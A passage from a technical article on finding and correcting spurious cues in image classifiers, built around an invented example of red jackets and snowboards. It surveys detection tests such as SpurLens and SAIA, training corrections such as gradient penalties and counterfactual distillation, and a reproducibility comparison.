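where ā is the average of the two accuracies. If a classifier scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the result is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, which allows a fair comparison between models that cope well with noise and models that don't. Robust ResNets turned out to depend on backgrounds relatively more than ordinary ones did. Singla and Feizi took their features from a robust ResNet, so their list may include background cues that matter less to ordinary classifiers, which is one reason to test each cue on the classifier in question.

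Adding noise to a region is a poor way to test whether a classifier relies on its colour. Noise disturbs edges and texture, but the random changes largely cancel out over an area. In a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts the average red value by about 0.008. A classifier that responds to the overall redness of a jacket could be almost unaffected, while one that responds to zips and stitching could fail. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that something in the region matters, but if accuracy doesn't drop, the classifier may still be using the region's colour.

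### Pictures with and without the feature

A developer can avoid editing altogether by comparing real photographs. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, did this for multimodal language models, asking each model whether it could see a given object. They define two gaps:

recognition gap = P("yes" | object and cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | cue, no object) − P("yes" | neither)

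For each object, GPT-4 suggested 32 cues, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and then filtered the list. An object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each remaining cue was present. The researchers compared the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs for each cue, using three wordings of the question, and kept the cue with the largest gap. The table gives averages for everyday objects in COCO, using the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked photographs for each object.

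| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Absent object reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

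These are small or older models, and Hosseini and colleagues advise against using the numbers to rank them. The recognition gaps are also somewhat inflated because the researchers report the largest gap for each object. If two groups of 100 pictures both had a true recognition rate of 85%, their measured rates would typically differ by about 5 points by chance, and the largest of 20 such differences would average about 9 points. However, the researchers compared their results with a random baseline and found the gaps statistically significant.

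Human annotators checked whether the cue was present in the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures, and they agreed with the automatic detector 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. The researchers also recalculated the recognition gap from human labels for 20 pairs of an object and a cue. These gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the automatic ones, where 1 would be perfect.

That agreement shows that the detector found the cues, but not that they caused the gap. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise because of the lighting or the angle as well as the missing street. The invented snowboard photographs have the same problem. Only 5 of the 365 snowboard pictures with a red jacket come from outside the school, compared with 45 of the 85 without one, so a gap between the two groups could come from the school's slope or camera. Comparing only the school's pictures would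 remove much of that difference, but would leave only 40 snowboarders without a red jacket.

SpurLens is also unlikely to test colour by itself. Its filters accept only physical things whose pixels are easy to point out, which rules out "sunlight", for example. Its instructions also specify one-word names, which would allow "jacket" but not "red jacket".

### The feature without the object

The most striking evidence is a picture that contains the cue but not the object and still gets the object's label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* looked for such pictures systematically. It examined combinations of units that vary together within a class rather than single units, because the five most important units often respond to much the same thing. For each combination, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it to activate the combination strongly. If both the resulting picture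 and the heatmaps mainly showed something other than the object, a researcher marked the feature as spurious. After a second person checked the marked features, 322 remained, across 233 ImageNet classes.

They then searched about 9 million photographs for ones that showed only the feature. Graffiti with no train was labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves with no animal were labelled "koala". Four different classifiers agreed on the examples, which suggests that the cause was the training photographs rather than a quirk of one network.

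The researchers collected 75 pictures for each of 100 of the features and measured how well a classifier separated them from real pictures of the class. An AUC of 1 would mean that the real object always received the higher probability. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, averaged 0.803 when trained only on the standard 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are classes themselves.

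These numbers don't measure how often classifiers mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a picture only if at least two of their four classifiers mislabelled it. The pictures do prove that the cue can be enough to produce the wrong label, which tests that add noise cannot prove.

Hosseini and colleagues created such pictures by deleting the patches that covered the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of pictures with a strong cue and 37.2% of those with a weak one, compared with 6.6% of completely black pictures. However, the shape of the gap may have revealed the object, which is not a problem with real photographs.

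The 135 invented photographs with a red jacket and no board would be a test of this kind. But if the classifier labelled many of them "snowboard", the cause might be the slope or any bright jacket, and the developer would still need to recolour the jackets to find out.

### What the tests establish about colour

Another option is to convert the images to greyscale. In a class-by-class analysis, Burgert and colleagues found that 94.2% of ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on colour, and 77.6% more on texture than on colour. In the other 22.4%, colour mattered at least as much as texture. Greyscale conversion can identify classes worth investigating, but it removes colour from the sky and skin as well as the jacket, so it can't isolate the effect of the jacket's colour.

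| Test | What a change in the output shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Turning red jackets another colour | The jacket's colour helps the classifier find real boards | Whether the edit changed anything else |
| Turning other jackets red | Red jackets can cause false alarms | Whether the edit changed anything else |
| Converting the picture to greyscale | Colour somewhere in the picture matters | Which object's colour it is |
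| Adding noise to the jacket | Something about that region matters | Whether it is colour, cloth or outline |
| Comparing pictures with and without red jackets | Recognition varies with red jackets | Whether the jacket or its usual surroundings are responsible |
| Showing red jackets without boards | A board is not necessary for the label | Whether the jacket, its colour or the scene is enough |

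Only the recolouring tests isolate the colour of the garment. They are also the only tests that work for a red coat labelled "coat", because no picture can show the coat's colour without showing the coat. However, somebody has to suspect the colour before they can run these tests.

### Candidates from language models

People used to supply these suspicions by guessing or studying heatmaps, but language models now supply many of them. The choice of model seems to matter little for everyday objects. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B for cues, 42% to 52% of the suggestions were nearly equivalent to one of GPT-4's. Models with similar training could also miss the same cues.

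Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the testing too. Their system, SAIA, uses a language model to suggest what a classifier might rely on, generate or edit pictures to test the idea (for example, by changing the colour of a suit), and revise the idea using the classifier's scores. It then generates 10 pictures that should score high if its conclusion is right and 10 that should score low. If the two groups' scores are too similar, it starts another round. Ten rounds cost about $3, and most runs stopped after two to four.

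The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies, including bus detectors that responded fully only to buses of one colour. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of systems that did not check their own conclusions. When a classifier required two attributes together, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, apparently because it stopped looking once it had one good explanation. It also did worse on unexpected dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. The researchers attribute this partly to confirmation bias in the underlying language model.

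SAIA's instructions included a hint about colour, since one of their two sample answers describes a dog classifier that prefers white dogs. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate features from image captions instead. It studies models that rank pictures by how well they match a search term. One model captions every picture, another extracts the things mentioned in the captions, and the system compares how often each one appears in the top results and in the whole collection.

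In a search for "person" among photographs of faces, the system picked out clothing unprompted. One model over-represented shirts by 6.1 percentage points, another under-represented black shirts by 5.9, and a third over-represented ties by 6.2. On a second collection, the differences were in the same direction but measured 0.4, 1.9 and 6.3 points, so only the difference for ties stayed about the same size. The "black shirt" result is the closest any of these systems came to reporting a clothing colour without being asked.

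Mistakes in the captions matter less than one might expect. If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

With α at 60% and β at 5%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 11 points. Errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it if α is larger than β. This assumes that the captioner is equally accurate in the top results and elsewhere. The system doesn't edit the images, so its results don't show whether the model responds to the black shirt or to something that often appears with it.

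A multimodal model's explanation of its own answer can also suggest features to test. Ding and colleagues ask a model why it gave an answer, use a language model to extract the visual evidence it cited, such as the "red color" of a car, and edit that evidence in the image. The model passes if its new explanation doesn't cite something that is no longer there, even if its answer stays the same because other evidence still supports it. In one case, a model still mentioned a racket's strings after the researchers replaced them with a solid surface. Six models each passed between 44% and 60% of these tests. Passing doesn't prove that a model relied on the evidence it cited.

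Some methods look for candidate features without a language model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes one that searches a classifier's internal representation for directions linked to its mistakes. The method recovered the colour cue in Coloured MNIST. It needs class labels for the pictures but no labels for the cue. Like other methods that depend on mistakes, it could miss a cue that usually leads to the right answer.

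Text classifiers are easier to test in this way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes each suspicious pattern along with a short program that checks whether a text contains it, and a separate model edits texts to test the pattern's effect. No equally simple program can check an image for a red jacket, so image systems have to rely on detectors and captions, which are sometimes wrong.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to judge whether a feature is relevant. One of SpurLens's filters uses GPT-4 to check whether the suggested feature is part of the object, which is essentially what Singla and Feizi asked their crowd workers. Li and colleagues leave the judgement to the people who use the classifier, because whether a dependency is harmful varies with the application.

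## Correcting a classifier with people's flags

Once recolouring tests confirm that a red jacket raises the snowboard score, and someone judges that it shouldn't, the developer can use that judgement in training. Training uses only numbers, so the developer must turn the flag into a term in the loss, a label on a new picture, or a greater weight for some photographs. The choice matters for colour because marking a region of a picture can't separate a garment's colour from the garment.

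### Penalising a flagged region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned marked regions into a penalty. For each photograph n, a person marks the pixels that should not matter. This gives a grid A, with 1 for every pixel value to ignore and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

loss = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if photograph n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The middle term measures how much the logarithms of the predicted probabilities would change if pixel value xₙᵢ changed slightly, and Aₙᵢ restricts it to flagged pixels. The last term discourages large weights θ, as ordinary training often does. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

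Suppose the classifier correctly gives "snowboard" a probability p of 0.9, and the log-odds of "snowboard" rise by 0.01 for each unit of red in one flagged pixel. With two classes, the derivative in the middle term is (1 − 2p) × 0.01, or −0.008. Squaring this and multiplying by λ₁, which was 1,000 in most of the experiments, adds 0.064 to the loss. The first term contributes 0.105, so the penalty is large enough for training to push the network to stop using that pixel.

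Accuracy on held-out photographs is a poor guide to choosing λ₁ if those photographs contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the loss's first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the network fails to learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Flagging the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

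Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Human Attention through Crowdsourced Patch Labeling*, showed crowd workers small patches of a photograph and asked whether each contained the object. This was up to 3.4 times faster than having them outline the object. The researchers combined the answers into a mask and penalised the classifier when its heatmap differed from the mask. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.2% on boats and horses, and from 57.0% to 61.3% on lipstick and moustaches.

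In one example, the heatmap from a classifier trained with hand-drawn outlines still highlighted a man's jacket when the classifier identified a moustache, while the heatmap from one trained with the patch masks highlighted the moustache. But the two kinds of mask gave almost the same accuracy. Training also adjusted the heatmaps directly to match the masks, so they are weaker evidence of what the classifier relies on than an ordinary classifier's heatmaps would be. Recolouring the jacket to see whether the prediction changes would be a better check.

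### Noise outside the object

Singla and colleagues used the masks from the extended Salient ImageNet study to train classifiers as well as test them. Their method, core risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on altered pictures:

x* = x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

The mask c is 1 on the core features and 0 elsewhere, and z is random noise. The noise leaves the object's pixels unchanged and makes all the others unreliable. Nobody has to flag the jacket, because the noise covers everything the workers did not accept as part of the object.

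Networks trained only on noisy pictures did worse on clean ones, so the researchers left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a penalty on gradients outside the object, similar to that of Ross and colleagues. The table gives averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, noise outside the object | Accuracy, noise on the object |
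|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Using both raised accuracy on pictures with noisy surroundings by about 12 points without lowering it on clean pictures. Some of that gain may come only from training on the same sort of noise that the test used. The result doesn't prove that the classifier would recognise a snowboarder in blue.

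### Why region flags are weak on colour

A jacket beside the snowboard lies outside the core mask, so both methods apply to it, but neither is well suited to an even patch of colour. As in the noise tests, random noise leaves the jacket's average redness almost unchanged. The gradient penalty sums squared gradients, so it is smaller when a cue is spread over many pixels. If a classifier's total sensitivity to redness is G, spread evenly over N pixels, the penalty is proportional to N × (G/N)², or G²/N. Over 1,000 pixels, it is a thousandth of the penalty for the same sensitivity in a single pixel. A developer can compensate with a higher λ₁, at the risk of suppressing finer details too much.

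If the label is "coat" and the classifier relies on the coat being red, the methods don't work at all. The coat is the object, so the mask c is 1, no noise is added and the coat stays red. A rater could flag the coat, but the penalty would then also discourage the network from using the collar and sleeves. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to colour among the faults that attribution methods can miss.

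### Flags on edited pictures

Bender and colleagues ask the teacher, who can be a person or a program, what an edit has changed instead of where the model looked. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, extends a version that Bender and other colleagues published in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. An image generator changes each photograph just enough to flip the classifier's answer.
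2. The teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edited picture joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged collection.

If the generator turns a snowboarder's jacket blue and the classifier's answer changes to "no snowboard", the teacher sees that the board is still there, and the picture goes into the training data labelled "snowboard". If the generator had erased the board instead, the teacher would accept the new answer, and the picture would not be needed. The method works equally well for a red coat that turns blue, because the teacher doesn't have to outline anything or name colour as the problem.

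Ordinary test accuracy can hide the fault, so the method also provides a substitute called feedback accuracy. This is the share of edits to held-out photographs that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. It rises as the classifier relies more on the object.

Most results so far come from an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation, rather than from people. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on artificial pictures of a small square, with a weaker correlation than in the main experiments. The square's brightness decided the class, and the background's brightness was the irrelevant cue. One round with the human teacher improved the classifier, though the oracle did better. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so careless raters could make a classifier much worse.

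The quality of the edits matters just as much. On a harder version of the same task, the researchers' generator raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, but two older generators did not improve it.

### Sorting photographs into groups

A simpler question for raters is whether a photograph contains a red jacket. Combined with the labels, the answers sort the 1,000 invented photographs into four groups:

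| | Red jacket | No red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | 365 | 85 |
| No snowboard | 135 | 415 |

The developer could balance the collection by keeping 85 photographs from each group, or could weight the photographs so that each group counts equally. With weighting, a snowboarder without a red jacket would count about 4.3 times as much as one with a red jacket. Either way, red jackets are split evenly between photographs with and without a snowboard, so a red jacket alone no longer predicts the label.

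Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts each group's weight during training, giving more to groups on which the network has had a high loss. It needs strong limits on the size of the network's parameters, because a large network can otherwise memorise the rare groups.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network, using a balanced set. This works if the earlier layers already detect the board and the last layer just gives the jacket too much weight. If the jacket kept the network from learning to detect the board at all, as can happen with gradient starvation, the last layer has little to use.

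The developer can also use groups to find a direction for colour inside the network. Subtracting the average internal representation of other snowboarders from that of snowboarders in red gives a direction v for "red jacket". P-ClArC removes that direction from every representation. RR-ClArC adds a penalty proportional to (g · v)², where g is the gradient of the class scores with respect to the representation. Comparing red coats with other coats would work the same way, so these methods can target an object's own colour. They can also remove useful information if the direction for red overlaps with the direction for the object.

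With many cues, sorting by hand becomes impractical. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, use people's flags on neural features to sort the photographs automatically. An image's score is the average, over the flagged features, of

(activation − class average) / class standard deviation

If a jacket feature's activation averages 3 in snowboard pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a picture with an activation of 6 scores 2 and one with no activation scores −2. The researchers retrain the last layer on low-scoring pictures and report that this narrows the accuracy gap between high- and low-scoring pictures with little downside. In a collection of faces, they found that a suit and tie was a cue for "male" and pink was a cue for "female". The lowest-ranked pictures lacked these cues, and comparing them with the highest-ranked pictures can make a colour easier to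 recognise than a heatmap does.

The low-scoring pictures need care because if the developer kept only snowboarders without red jackets but left the red jackets in the other class, red would become evidence against a snowboard.

### Random recolouring and greyscale

The most direct remedy for a colour cue is to make colour unreliable during training. The developer can give each jacket a new random colour every time the classifier trains on its photograph. The developer should also recolour jackets in the photographs without a snowboard, because otherwise the classifier could learn to use traces of the editing as a cue.

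Shifting the hue of the whole picture doesn't require outlining the jacket. The jacket turns green or purple, while the snow stays white because white has no hue. However, a vivid jacket stays vivid. Training on greyscale images removes both hue and vividness but keeps lightness, so a dark jacket is still a dark patch on the snow. Both methods change colour everywhere, including where it is useful.

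In Coloured Fashion-MNIST, if every item gets a random colour, only shape predicts the label, so accuracy can't exceed 75%. That limit is 65 points higher than the accuracy from following colour if the colours reverse in new pictures, but 10 points lower if they stay the same. The two approaches are equally accurate when colour agrees with the label in 75% of new pictures.

Training in greyscale should reduce accuracy only a little for snowboards, which come in every colour, and more for northern cardinals or tissue samples. The losses that Burgert and colleagues measured on greyscale medical images are probably larger than greyscale training would cause, because a network trained without colour can learn to use other cues. For example, the re-identification network trained on both colour and greyscale copies recognised far more people in greyscale pictures than standard systems did, and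 did no worse on ordinary ones.

Varying the training pictures is not enough if the property that matters stays the same. When Bender and colleagues let an image generator vary the pictures without feedback, accuracy on tissue samples with a misleading colour cast stayed at 55.3%. Recolouring only the flagged object avoids most of the side effects elsewhere, but someone has to identify that object.

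### The methods under equal conditions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five of these methods on the same faulty ResNet-18 classifiers. Most of the collections had only 1,000 pictures, and in the "strong" versions the irrelevant cue matched the class in 98% of pictures. That left eight training pictures in each of the two rare groups. The table gives each method's accuracy averaged over the four groups. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

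| Task and irrelevant cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background brightness (strong) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark (strong) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (strong) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
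| Cancer; colour cast (strong) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer; colour cast (one class only) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicle stage; size (as collected) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation had the best average in six of the nine comparisons, three of which are not shown here. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, and the method's scores on the five tests common to both papers are identical, so this isn't independent confirmation. The method also had the advantage of an oracle trained on balanced data. The study used four edits of each picture, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pairs. At the 10 cents per judgement that Singla and Feizi paid, judging each pair once would cost about $400.

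The colour-cast results are the most relevant to clothing, although the cast covers the whole picture. Samples from one hospital looked pink and those from another looked more purple. When the cast was misleading for only one class, counterfactual distillation did not raise average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined the edited pictures but could not find the reason for the failure, and finding it might take a pathologist.

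Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because its balanced set usually had only 32 pictures. These all came from the original training data, and the classifiers already labelled nearly all of them correctly, which left little error to learn from. The method did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group.

The choice of each classifier's final version also depended partly on luck, because the validation sets usually had two pictures per rare group, and a classifier that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. This affected RR-ClArC most, because it has many settings to try and small changes to them had large effects.

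Getting group labels is another obstacle. The researchers tried software that clusters similar heatmaps, but it worked reliably only for background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the software's labels in one rare group were right, and RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Red jackets should be easier to sort, since people can see them without a heatmap.

### When another cue takes over

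Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues named a 2023 paper *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* after this problem.

In the invented photographs, correcting the jacket alone could produce a classifier that relies on the snowboard school's slope instead. A classifier that answers "snowboard" whenever it recognises that slope would be right for 850 of the 1,000 photographs, compared with 780 for the jacket rule. While the network relies on the jacket, much of the error that would lead it to learn the slope is already gone, and the total push towards the slope is 63. Without the jacket, that push is 150 at the start of training. The push towards the board rises less, from 169 to 225.

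Ross and colleagues caused such a switch deliberately. Their tiny coloured images could be classified by whether the four corners were the same colour or by whether three pixels in the top row were all different colours. Networks always learned the corner rule unless they were penalised for using the corners, in which case they learned the top-row rule. Marking 50 images, 0.2% of the collection, was enough to cause the switch if every training batch included marked examples.

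One option is to correct for several cues at once. Core risk minimisation adds noise to the slope as well as the jacket. In counterfactual distillation, the generator can edit several features of each photograph separately, so the teacher can reject the edit that changes the slope as well as the one that changes the jacket. Delzer and Bender expect this to work in principle, but each of their data sets had only one designated irrelevant cue.

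Ross and colleagues also suggest training a series of classifiers, each penalised for using what the previous one used, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy without any human marking. But by the last round some classifiers had started using the squares again, so the developer has to keep testing.

### Groups that lose accuracy

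A cue that is irrelevant to the label can still help some people or places more than others. In Khani and Liang's example, the true weight on z₂ is 2, and the spurious feature changes the model's effective weight from 0 to α. Suppose α is 1.5 in one group and −1 in another. Removing the feature raises the error per unit of z₂ from 0.5 to 2 in the first group and lowers it from 3 to 2 in the second. The average error could rise or fall, depending on the sizes of the groups.

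Corrections can also harm a group when they work badly. On the smiling task with the strong watermark cue, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered the worst group from 7.3% to 4.8%.

Defenders of these methods can reply that a correction need not remove the cue completely. Singla and colleagues give the example of a match whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame isn't part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is there. Their method trains in the ordinary way on any picture without a core mask. Ross and colleagues also chose a penalty over deleting the flagged pixels, partly because people's marks can be wrong.

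The combined method of Singla and colleagues did not reduce average accuracy on clean pictures across 1,000 classes, but accuracy could still have fallen for matchsticks. A developer would need to compare accuracy for each group before and after the correction. For the snowboard classifier, those groups include the school's own pupils, whose red jackets may have helped the classifier whenever snow covered the board.
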